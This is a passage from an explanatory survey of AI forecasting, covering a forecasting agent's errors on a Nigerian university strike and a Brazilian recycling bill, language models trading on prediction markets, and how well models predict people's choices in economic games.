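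The union had announced a sequence of an ultimatum, a warning strike and an indefinite strike. Its president, Chris Piwuna, said the next stage "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent also read that many local branches had voted to continue, recalled that earlier warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones, and gave a final forecast of 72%.

On October 22, the union suspended the warning strike and gave the government a month. When rumors of a new strike spread in November, the union's national office denied them. Just before Christmas, the two sides signed an agreement that included a 40% raise.

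Liptay and colleagues conclude that the agent mistook a bargaining position for a commitment. A union leader has good reason to sound determined whether or not the union plans to strike, because a credible threat may win a better offer, which would make a strike unnecessary. Piwuna had also said that the union would meet after the two weeks to decide what to do. The agent noted this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning.

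The stronger system listed four reasons to expect no strike. The talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands. The union usually gave the government several weeks' grace after suspending a warning strike. The union could also wait without losing face because Nigeria's main labor federation had issued a separate four-week ultimatum. Finally, Nigerian universities close for Christmas.

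Only the point about saving face clearly requires thinking about how the union's leaders saw their situation. The grace period and the Christmas break are recurring patterns that a forecaster could find in a record of past disputes and an academic calendar. So part of the stronger system's advantage came from using more regularities, much as a weather forecaster uses typical late-October conditions. The agent also used the tendency of warning strikes to escalate, but it didn't weigh that pattern against the others.

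### The Brazilian bill

Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a vote on a bill to promote a "circular economy", in which businesses reuse and recycle more of their materials. Each time, the session ended before the vote. The Opus agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing by the end of the year. It cited these delays, some unresolved procedural requests, and industry groups' complaint that the text had become a "legislative monster".

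The house passed the bill on October 29, twelve days before Brazil was due to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit. A group of environmentalist lawmakers had listed the bill among those Congress should pass as a legacy for the event. The stronger system had identified the summit as a powerful reason to act and had given the bill a 70% chance of passing.

In its first run, the agent made 17 searches, mostly about bill numbers and procedure, and none mentioned the summit or the climate. It never examined why the government might want the bill passed then. It did find that the government, the opposition and industry had reached an agreement on September 24 meant to address the complaints industry had made two weeks earlier, but it still gave those complaints a lot of weight.

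Better searching would have helped, but not enough. In the second run, the agent came across COP30 but raised its forecast only to 35%. It still relied mainly on the bill's record of delays, even though it had the most important fact about the government's incentives.

The agent took a leader's public statement too seriously in Nigeria, but in Brazil it gave too little weight to the finance minister's statement that the bill was a priority. A general rule to discount what leaders say would have improved the Nigeria forecast and made the Brazil forecast worse. Making the agent less confident would have moved both forecasts toward 50% but not past it. To get both right, the agent had to judge whether each speaker was bluffing or had a reason to follow through.

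### How much the 24 errors reveal

The sample can't show how often the agent misjudges leaders, because Liptay and colleagues chose forecasts that had gone badly. The 24 errors are 18% of the forecasts they reviewed but less than 2% of all the questions. The remaining questions may include more such errors, since an agent can misunderstand a government and still guess correctly what it will do.

Choosing cases where one system failed also makes the other look better than it is. If two forecasters are equally good but often disagree, and a researcher picks the questions on which the first did much worse, the second will seem more skilled even though it isn't. FutureSearch's system was more accurate overall, but by only 0.011, so these two cases exaggerate its advantage. There are surely other questions on which it identified a powerful incentive and nothing happened.

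The stronger system is also AI, so its forecasts of 30% and 70% suggest that a language model can reason about bluffs or incentives when researchers organize its work differently. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes without help. The researchers couldn't test Claude Opus 4.7 because it had already learned some of the outcomes.

The habits that set the stronger system apart may not be specific to forecasting people. Liptay and colleagues had a language model rank ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in each forecast's written explanation. Considering how the forecast might be wrong ranked in the top three in 38% of the stronger system's explanations and under 10% of the Opus agent's. That habit would also help someone forecasting a flood. The gap was smaller for attention to the powerful people involved, at 43% to 34%. However, the stronger system's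 explanations followed a set structure that the others lacked, which may have affected the rankings.

The study has no comparable review of errors about physical events, which is its most important gap for the question of transfer. Most of its questions were about governments, courts and the economy, so most of the agent's serious errors were bound to involve people. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain their finding.

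A researcher could fill the gap by collecting a few hundred questions about storms, rivers and temperatures, choosing the agent's worst forecasts in the same way, and asking experts on those subjects to review them. Wang and colleagues' test environment would be suitable because it records every step of an agent's research on both weather and politics. If reviewers found serious reasoning errors in about 18% of the worst weather forecasts too, the agent's trouble forecasting leaders' decisions would look like part of a general difficulty in weighing evidence.

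## Financial and prediction markets

Someone who forecasts a strike for a newspaper only has to be right about the strike, but someone who buys a contract on it also needs other traders to be wrong. The price already reflects what those traders know, so a buyer can understand unions very well and still lose money.

### Why prices are hard to beat

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a union strikes is trading at 60 cents, and a trader notices that the union has just booked buses to its picket lines. If the booking makes a strike 80% likely, each contract is worth 80 cents, so the trader keeps buying until the price gets close to that. Anyone who reads about the buses the next day is too late to profit. The efficient market hypothesis extends this reasoning to conclude that if prices reflect all available information, nobody can consistently beat the market.

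Profitable price patterns shrink when traders act on them. If a share usually rose by 1% on Fridays, traders would buy it on Thursdays. Their buying would raise Thursday's price and reduce Friday's rise, and they would stop only when the remaining gain no longer covered the cost of trading.

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway. From 1965 to 2002, its annual gains were about 16 percentage points higher than those of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. From 2003 to 2022, there was no significant difference. Imitators may have removed Buffett's advantage, but the company had also become much larger, and interest rates had fallen.

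The efficient market hypothesis can't be exactly true, because if prices already reflected everything, nobody would earn anything from the research that keeps prices accurate. Pricing errors are most likely to persist where little money is at stake. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Kalshi's prices were more accurate than every poll-based model in the 2024 US presidential and Senate races. Its markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, attracted little trading and were less accurate.

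A market can also add a strategic element to forecasting natural events. Traders' forecasts affect the price of a contract on tomorrow's temperature in New York, though not the temperature itself. All traders can read the official forecast, so one who merely agrees with it has no reason to expect a profit.

### A good forecast can be a worthless bet

Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, the true probability is 62%, and the exchange charges a fee of 2 cents per contract. A buyer who knows the true probability can expect to make:

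0.62 × $1.00 − $0.60 − $0.02 = $0.00

The buyer's forecast is perfect, and better than the market's, but it earns nothing.

Actual fees may be lower. An AI trader run on Kalshi for *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) paid $26.31 in fees on 2,657 contracts, or about 1 cent each. But traders also face a gap between the buying price and the lower selling price. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gap is often 2 to 5 cents. If it is 4 cents, centered on 60, the buyer pays 62 cents and has no advantage left even before the fee.

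Anyone can forecast as well as the price by repeating it, so doing so takes no skill. Showing that a forecaster is slightly better than the price requires a lot of data. On contracts like this one, repeating the price gives an expected Brier score of 0.2360, and knowing the true probability gives 0.2356. Distinguishing that difference clearly from chance would take about 9,400 independent contracts.

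### Shop sales and share prices

Two competitions run by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis allow a comparison between a market and more ordinary human behavior. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes the M5 competition, in which entrants forecast Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores over 28 days. The main benchmark was exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent days more weight.

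The M6 competition covered 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. Every four weeks for about a year from March 2022, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on. They also chose how to invest.

*Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) reports that only 7.5% of the 5,507 teams in M5 beat exponential smoothing. In M6, 23% of teams beat the forecasting benchmark. The two percentages aren't comparable, so they don't show that the share prices in M6 were easier to forecast than the shop sales in M5. Exponential smoothing is a strong benchmark because it uses each product's sales history, and M5 was open to anyone on Kaggle, a large website for data-science contests.

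The M5 winner beat exponential smoothing by 22.4%, so the sales data contained a lot of structure that the simple method had missed. Teams could use prices, promotions and holidays as well as past sales. Shoppers don't change what they buy because someone has predicted it, and a retailer can use a pattern to stock its shelves without making the pattern disappear.

M6 also tested whether better forecasts led to better investments. Makridakis and colleagues found no clear connection. Teams' forecasting ranks accounted for about 10% of the variation in their investment ranks (R² = 0.099). The best forecasters tended to choose relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts.

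One possible reason is that some useful forecasts don't help anyone choose what to buy. A volatile stock is more likely than a steady one to finish in the top or bottom fifth. A team that gives it a 35% chance of each outcome may score well, but has no reason to expect the stock to go up rather than down.

Most M6 teams invested badly. *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (2024) reports an average information ratio of −3.4 for the teams and 0.45 for the benchmark portfolio. The ratio measures returns relative to how much they vary.

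### Six models trading real money

Zhang and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. The researchers chose 29 series of contracts for them. From February 9 the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could choose from the whole exchange. In this table, the win rate is the share of positions held until the outcome that made money:

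| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi win rate | Polymarket return | Polymarket win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 30.9% | −0.1% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | −20.0% | 51.9% | −1.9% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 48.0% | −0.4% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 41.0% | −2.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 28.8% | −1.8% | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0% | No trades |

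The models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, but that average includes one model that never traded there, and the test was half as long as the one on Kalshi. On Kalshi, the models had lost an average of 13.8% by February 14 and lost about 12% of what was left over the next three weeks, which is still much worse than on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether the models chose better contracts on Polymarket or found more favorable prices. The models may also have risked less money there. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, made 155 trades on Polymarket and lost less than 2%, even though it won only one in seven of the trades it held to the end.

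The models' Kalshi results allow only a weak comparison between forecasting weather and forecasting politics, because weather made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions. Win rates on weather contracts ranged from 15.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 53.3% for Grok 4.20. Claude Opus 4.5 won 37.8% of its weather bets and 53.3% of its political ones, but the political figure rests on eight wins in only 15 contracts held to the end, so its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Gemini 3 Pro won two of its three political bets.

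A win rate is also a poor measure of skill unless the prices are known. If a contract costs 20 cents and the price is accurate, it should win one time in five. GLM-4.7 won about one in ten of its settled Polymarket bets but almost broke even. Someone who buys contracts at 95 cents can win 94% of the time and still lose money.

A model that forecasts the weather well can still have a low win rate on weather contracts, because the contracts pay for forecasting it better than other traders, who may be using specialist weather models.

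Luck and trading costs make the results even harder to interpret. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6. Five days later it lost 9% in one session, when several related bets failed together, and it finished down 20%. It had made 10.9% in an earlier 23-day trial, so a profitable month is weak evidence of lasting skill. The models also closed more than half of their positions early, which can mean paying the gap between buying and selling prices each time.

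Newer models don't clearly do better. *ForecastGym*, a benchmark published in November 2026, tested a simple trading rule on forecasts from four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, that were not given the market price. When the rule held each contract until the outcome, it lost an average of 3.7 to 5.7 cents per dollar. But with only 214 to 278 trades per model, the margins of error were more than 20 cents either way, so the true result could be a sizable profit or a much larger loss.

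### Turning accuracy into profit

Bet size matters as well as the forecast. Suppose eleven contracts each cost 50 cents. On ten of them, the true probability is 45%, but a forecaster says 55%. On the last, the forecaster correctly says 80%. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market because the one large improvement outweighs the ten small errors.

If the forecaster buys one of each contract, the ten errors cost an average of 5 cents each and the good forecast earns 30 cents, for an expected loss of 20 cents. If the forecaster instead buys 5 of each of the ten and 30 of the last, the errors cost $2.50 and the good forecast earns $9.00, so the same forecasts produce an expected profit of $6.50.

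Gu and colleagues prove that betting in proportion to the disagreement with the market works in general. Let q be the price, p the forecaster's probability, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Buying 2(p − q) contracts, or betting against the event when that number is negative, makes a profit of:

(q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)²

The first two terms are the difference between the market's Brier score and the forecaster's. The last term is never negative. So a forecaster with a better average score than the market will make money, as long as trading costs and the effect of the bets on the price are small enough.

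The last term also means that a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 50 cents, the true probability is 60%, and the forecaster says 90%. The market is closer to the true probability, but the forecaster pays 50 cents for a contract worth 60.

To see how much the size of the bets matters in practice, Gu and colleagues simulated trades from 94,453 AI forecasts about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. They tested 18 combinations of models and prompts, and five were clearly more accurate than the market. Here are the returns for one version each of four models:

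| Model | More accurate than the market? | Equal bets | Proportional bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 9% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 4% | 17% |

These models did much better than those in Prediction Arena, partly because most of them are newer. But the simulation assumed that the bets wouldn't move the price, which is unrealistic for large bets in small markets. One of the researchers also works for Kalshi, which has an interest in showing that skilled traders can profit.

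Betting in proportion to one's disagreement with the market is dangerous for a forecaster who is less accurate than the market. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) applied five betting rules to the same archived forecasts from an AI agent that traded on Polymarket. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%. Betting $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. Proportional betting lost 55.5%, because it put the most money on some of the agent's worst mistakes.

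The study's own betting rule gained 15.9% from the same forecasts. It rejected bets when the data were out of date, the model's confidence was low or the market was too small, and it limited how much the agent could stake. But the rule led to only 42 trades, so a few large winners could account for the profit.

Many of the older models that Gu and colleagues studied were also wrong more often when they disagreed strongly with the market. Seven of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the right side more than half the time when their forecasts were close to the market price, but less than 30% of the time when their forecasts were almost 50 percentage points away from it.

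Training a model to predict more accurately may not improve its trading. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training improved an agent's accuracy but worsened its returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8%. A model can raise its accuracy by betting on favorites, but favorites are expensive, so they return little profit when they win.

### What the winning trades relied on

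In their live trial in April and May 2026, Gu and colleagues had an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi with $200. After 26 days it had $360.67, a return of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return falls to 24%, which means a few bets produced much of the profit.

The trades the researchers describe show what kind of skill can make money. One contract was on whether the US president would sign any executive orders between April 19 and 25. Traders put the chance at about 66% while a new order on mental health treatments was in the news. The agent found that the president had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count. It cut its forecast to 31% and bet against another order. The president signed none that week, and the agent made $19.23.

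Another contract was on whether an official report would put the US oil reserve above 415 million barrels. It cost only 12 cents because the government had announced a release of 172 million barrels. The agent had also been betting on a fall, but it reversed its bet when it found that the report would count the oil as of 7 a.m. on a Friday, the day the government awarded the first contracts for the release. The reported level hadn't changed, and after its earlier losses the agent made $45.65.

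In the executive order trade, the agent guessed that other traders had confused the dates, but it could have made the bet knowing only the date of the order and the terms of the contract. The oil trade likewise depended on how officials measure the reserve, not on what they wanted. Earlier experiments linked human traders' theory of mind to forecasting prices, but these trades relied more on careful reading, which would help just as much with a question about rainfall.

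One of the largest simulated returns came from a question about rainfall. On January 25, 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 98% chance that Dallas would get more than 2 inches of rain that month. Gemini 3 put the chance at 22% after finding that less than half an inch had fallen and less than another inch was forecast. It also detected that the market gave more than 3 inches a higher probability than more than 2 inches, which cannot be correct. The total stayed below 2 inches, and a bet against more than 2 inches would have returned 20 times the stake.

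These examples show how an AI trader can win but not how often it does, because the researchers picked them. They still suggest that some market profits come from knowing about the world rather than outthinking rivals, especially when the rivals have been careless.

### Federal Reserve decisions

A small committee at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI forecasting system with market prices and superforecasters on the Fed's decisions since November 2024. The test controlled for what the AI could have learned about the outcomes during training.

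The AI did about as well as the market, largely because it based its forecasts on the market's. It wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting. For the September 2025 meeting, it had started from Polymarket and a tool that derives probabilities from the prices of interest-rate futures. This method is sensible because traders have already studied the committee's speeches and hints. But as with the models that copied the prices they saw on ForecastBench, matching the market this way is no evidence that the AI understands the committee.

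Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Fed decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates. But if the market's figure was 92%, a forecast of 100% does better in the long run only if such cuts happen more than 96% of the time, which a single cut can't establish.

Good Judgment also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, after which futures prices swung toward an end to rate increases. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. This is a better example of independent judgment because the market and the forecasters disagreed more. However, Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and chose both cases. The Fed also holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so even the full test covers little more than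 a dozen decisions.

### Profits that AI companies report

Some AI companies claim to far outperform the market. In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the founder of Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25%. Its portfolio was market-neutral, so its value shouldn't depend on whether the overall market rises or falls.

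Alexander believes these claims, but they come from founders with something to sell, and the article includes no audited accounts. Founders whose systems lost money also have less reason to talk about them. Still, luck alone is unlikely to explain Preseen's figure. Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost 16 doublings, and someone staking everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses would win them all about once in 65,000 attempts.

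Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the AI forecasts any one event better than the best people do. Alexander points out that a person might need hours to find a mispriced contract and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can check hundreds of markets a week, so a small advantage, or just being the first to notice an obvious mistake, can add up to a large profit.

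The founder of Preseen didn't expect to repeat the result. He told Alexander that Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, that his AI had already taken it, and that people with similar systems were beginning to compete with him.

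## How well models predict people's choices in games

A trader can lose money despite a good forecast, and an agent may misjudge a strike because it missed a news story. Games remove most of these complications because everyone knows the rules and payoffs, there is no news to find, and the forecaster only has to predict what the players will choose.

Suppose two strangers choose at the same time, player 1 between A and B, and player 2 between C and D. Player 2 earns $6 from D and $3 from C, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 earns:

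| | Player 2 picks C | Player 2 picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | $10 | $0 |
| Player 1 picks B | $4 | $5 |

Player 2 should pick D, so player 1 does best with B, and (B, D) is the Nash equilibrium. But a player 1 who ignores player 2's payoffs might treat C and D as equally likely and prefer A, which would then pay $5 on average, compared with $4.50 for B. In level-k models, this is level-1 reasoning.

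To test a forecaster, researchers have many people play as player 1 and ask the forecaster what share will pick A. Suppose 60% do. The equilibrium forecast is 0%, which has a squared error of 0.36. A blind guess of 50% does better, with an error of 0.01. A behavioral model, which allows for shallow reasoning and mistakes, might predict 62%, with an error of 0.0004. A language model's score is hard to interpret without comparing it to all three.

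### Learning human play from data

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, ran this kind of test on 2,416 games. They recruited 4,900 people to play 20 games each and recorded 93,460 choices. The players got no feedback and faced a new opponent each time, so they couldn't learn about each other.

The behavioral models in the study use this formula:

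P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × (EU(A) − EU(B))))

EU is the player's expected gain from an option, given a guess about the opponent, and η measures how reliably the player picks the option with the higher EU. If η is zero, the player chooses at random. In the invented game, a level-1 player expects 50 cents more from A and has a 62% chance of picking it if η is 1.

The researchers also trained a neural network that received only the payoffs and had to predict how often people chose each option. It had no built-in notion of beliefs or reasoning. They then rated each model's "completeness", where 0% means no better than random forecasts and 100% means as good as the network:

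| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with random errors and dislike of risk | 82% |
| Two steps of reasoning, with error rates that vary by game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning also varies by game | 97% |

The improvement from 82% to 96% came mostly from accounting for people's tendency to make more mistakes in complicated games. Differences in how well players responded to their own beliefs mattered more than differences in how they judged their opponents.

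The network extracts patterns from past human play, much as a learned weather model extracts them from past weather. So one method can forecast both natural regularities and strategic behavior, at least when the players are strangers who choose once and never see the forecast. The method also needs a lot of data. A language model has to forecast a new game from whatever it learned about people from its training text.

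### Expecting too much rationality

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out that the books and articles that language models learn from may make people look more logical than they are, because editors remove mistakes. They tested language models on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The second gamble is worth $6 on average, but a cautious person may still take the $5.

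When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about which gamble a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always picking the gamble worth more on average. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. More capable models generally predicted more rational choices.

These were all-or-nothing predictions, and naming the more popular gamble doesn't imply that everyone will choose it. But the pattern was similar when Liu and colleagues asked for percentages. They also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, and those predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions about people were. GPT-4o could evidently predict imperfect choices, but it didn't do so when asked about people.

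The error isn't specific to strategic behavior, because nobody in these gambles is trying to outguess anyone else. But it would still make forecasts of games less accurate. In the invented game, for example, a forecaster who expects everyone to be rational would predict that nobody picks A.

The newer studies mostly examine the models' own choices, so it is less clear whether current models are better at forecasting people's choices between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models still maximize expected gains by default. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models responded more like people on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs.

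### Guessing how far others will reason

In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, overestimating people means guessing too low. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, had five models from 2024 play it 50 times against each of several described groups, copying experiments that other researchers had run with people. The winning guesses below follow from the human averages in groups of 18:

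| Opponents | Human average | Winning guess | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students of various subjects | 36.7 | 24 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| Game theory conference audiences | 19.0 | 12 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 |

Most of the models guessed lower than people did, but this alone doesn't show that they overestimated their opponents, because a good player should guess below the average. Against the mixed group of students, GPT-4o's guess was only about 3 points too low, while Llama's, which almost matched the human average, was about 12 points too high. Gemini, however, consistently overestimated its opponents.

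GPT-4o and Claude instead exaggerated the difference between beginners and experts, guessing too high against economics students and too low against game theorists. The winning guess was 7 points lower against the game theorists than against the students, but GPT-4o's guess was 18 points lower and Claude's was 15 points lower.

None of these guesses is purely a forecast of the group's choices, because the instructions also told each model that it belonged to the group and had the same skills. A model can guess wrong without misjudging people. In the two-player version, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does, yet the models' average guesses ranged from 10 to 46. Asking directly for the group's average would be a better test.

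Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tried to make GPT-4o better at predicting people's choices. They started with a game in which each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. They wrote instructions telling the model to reason at different depths and found the mix of instructions that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people. They then used the same mix to predict choices in 1,500 new games, sampled at random from 883,320, and had 4,500 people play them.

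In the average game, the instructed GPT-4o gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without the instructions, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as an established behavioral model. Instructions based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types sometimes fitted one version of the original game but failed on others. Part of GPT-4o's error was therefore a poor default assumption about how many steps of reasoning people take, and a small amount of human data was enough to improve that assumption.

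### What has changed with newer models

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It compared 20 models on records from MobLab, a platform for economics experiments, and on surveys and other tasks. In the table, "distance" measures how far the predicted distribution of first-round choices is from the real one. Random variation between samples of people would produce a distance of about 2. "Error" is the average difference, on a scale of 0 to 100, between a person's next choice and the model's prediction of it from their earlier choices.

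| Model | Distance | Error | Two-thirds games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.5 | 18.1 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 22.0 | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 19.4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 16% |

GPT-4.1 is much older than the other three models, but it did about as well on these tasks. No model won more than 17% of its two-thirds games against recorded human players. Whether 17% is a good result depends on group size, since six equally skilled players would each win about that often. The error of 17.7 is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as repeating each person's last choice.

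The clearest weakness is that the models predict too little variation among people. Across nine tasks, including surveys, the spread of predictions from the leading general-purpose models was only 53% to 70% of the spread in real people's responses. If half the players in a game guess 20 and half guess 50, a forecast that everyone will guess 35 gets the average right but is wrong about every player.

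The older finding that models are more rational than people holds in some games but not others. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of comparisons between people and language models, reports that models still choose closer to the equilibrium than people do in games where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and that such differences have persisted across model generations. But in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster found a game in which models depart from the equilibrium just as people do.

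The game is a version of matching pennies with one unusually large prize. One player, the matcher, gets $80 if both coins show heads, $20 if both show tails and $10 if they differ. The opponent gets $20 if the coins differ and $10 if they match. In equilibrium, the matcher still shows heads half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other split. In a 2001 experiment with the same proportions between prizes, 96% of matchers chose heads. The six models Foster tested, which included Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose heads between 95% and 99.7% of the time.

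Playing the opponent takes more foresight because that player has to expect the big prize to tempt the matcher. Against a matcher who shows heads 96% of the time, the opponent earns an average of $10.40 from heads and $19.60 from tails, so the opponent should always show tails. GPT-6 Luna still showed heads in 23% of its choices as the opponent. It went for the big prize when it played the matcher, but didn't fully allow for another player doing the same.

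Foster also found that when the two options were equally attractive, the three commercial models picked whichever came first in the instructions at least 96% of the time. An experimenter who never swapped the order could mistake this order effect for a strategy. Software can also cause false results. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release, which had recorded default values as models' choices and used the wrong equilibrium for one game.

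A harder game gives a better idea of how the strongest models compare with people. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. No division is best against all others, so an entrant has to anticipate what the rest will do. In the final tournament, 207 entries from people and 207 from language models all played each other.

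People took all of the top ten places, but the best models of 2025 outplayed the typical volunteer among the 207 who entered. The published scores imply that the average human entry won about 238 of its 413 matches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 291 and GPT-5 277. The models' overall average was only about 175 because the field included many small and old ones.

### Repeated games

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in games where the same players meet repeatedly and can learn from each other's moves. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination. In one such game, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, and a sensible solution is to take turns. Asking GPT-4 to predict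 the other player's move before choosing its own changed how it played, so without that request it may not have been using predictions it could make.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied a game in which four players can each pay into a shared pot. People typically start by contributing about half their money and contribute less over time. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family kept their contributions steady or raised them, and didn't cut them even when the instructions identified the final round. Teo concludes that these models' level of reasoning is set at the start and doesn't change. This conclusion probably shouldn't be extended to other models, since Teo cites a comparison of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the last round.

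Frontier models have also become better at following an opponent's play. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that these models can show deeper strategic behavior than people in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The poor results from GPT-3 and GPT-4 are therefore a bad guide to what current models can do.

A model can play well without predicting its opponent well. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compared a model's beliefs about its opponent's strategy with its moves. In most games, the model made better moves when its beliefs were correct. Against an opponent that chose at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but made the best move 87% of the time, because defecting was best whatever the opponent did.

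### Centaur and its critics

Another approach is to train a language model on what people have done in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by training a version of Meta's Llama on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. The collection includes more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in experiments ranging from memory tests to gambles and games. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than the original Llama did, and better than specialized psychological models in almost every experiment.

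Results were more mixed in Huang and colleagues' comparison of 20 models. Centaur ranked second at predicting how a population's responses would be distributed, and its predictions had 93% of the real spread. But it ranked 18th at predicting individuals' responses. Its average error on a person's next choice in a game was 23.3, compared with 17.7 for Claude Opus 5, and it won only 4% of its two-thirds games.

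Training models on behavioral data seems to improve forecasts of groups more than forecasts of individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two other models on a wider range of behavioral data, scores on group distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while individual predictions improved by 4% to 12%. This would help an insurer estimating how many unions will strike more than an employer trying to predict whether one union will.

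Critics mainly dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of human thinking. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system can match people's choices without reaching them the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur contains no hypothesis about mental mechanisms. It adds that Centaur would probably do well on any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from people.

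If that is right, Centaur's success reflects general skill with patterns more than an understanding of minds. Researchers could check by training the same Llama model on rainfall or river records written in the same format. The lack of a mechanism matters less to someone who only wants forecasts, as long as new situations resemble the experiments in the training data. It becomes a bigger problem when the rules change, because the patterns the model learned can break, as patterns in inflation and unemployment can when a government changes its policy.

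### Stories about beliefs

Psychologists often test theory of mind with short stories. In one kind, someone reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn but can't see inside. The test-taker has to say what this person thinks is in the bag. Answering correctly, with "chocolate", requires keeping the person's belief separate from the truth.

Researchers disagree about what it means when a language model correctly answers questions about stories involving false beliefs. In 2023, Michal Kosinski presented such answers as evidence that theory of mind may have emerged in language models. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to the stories, such as making a labeled bag transparent, caused a model to fail. These stories are common in psychology papers, so a model could learn that the answer is usually whatever the label says. The failures were in older models and may not occur in newer ones,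 but the objection to the method still stands, because a model could get a familiar story right either by reasoning or by repeating a remembered pattern.

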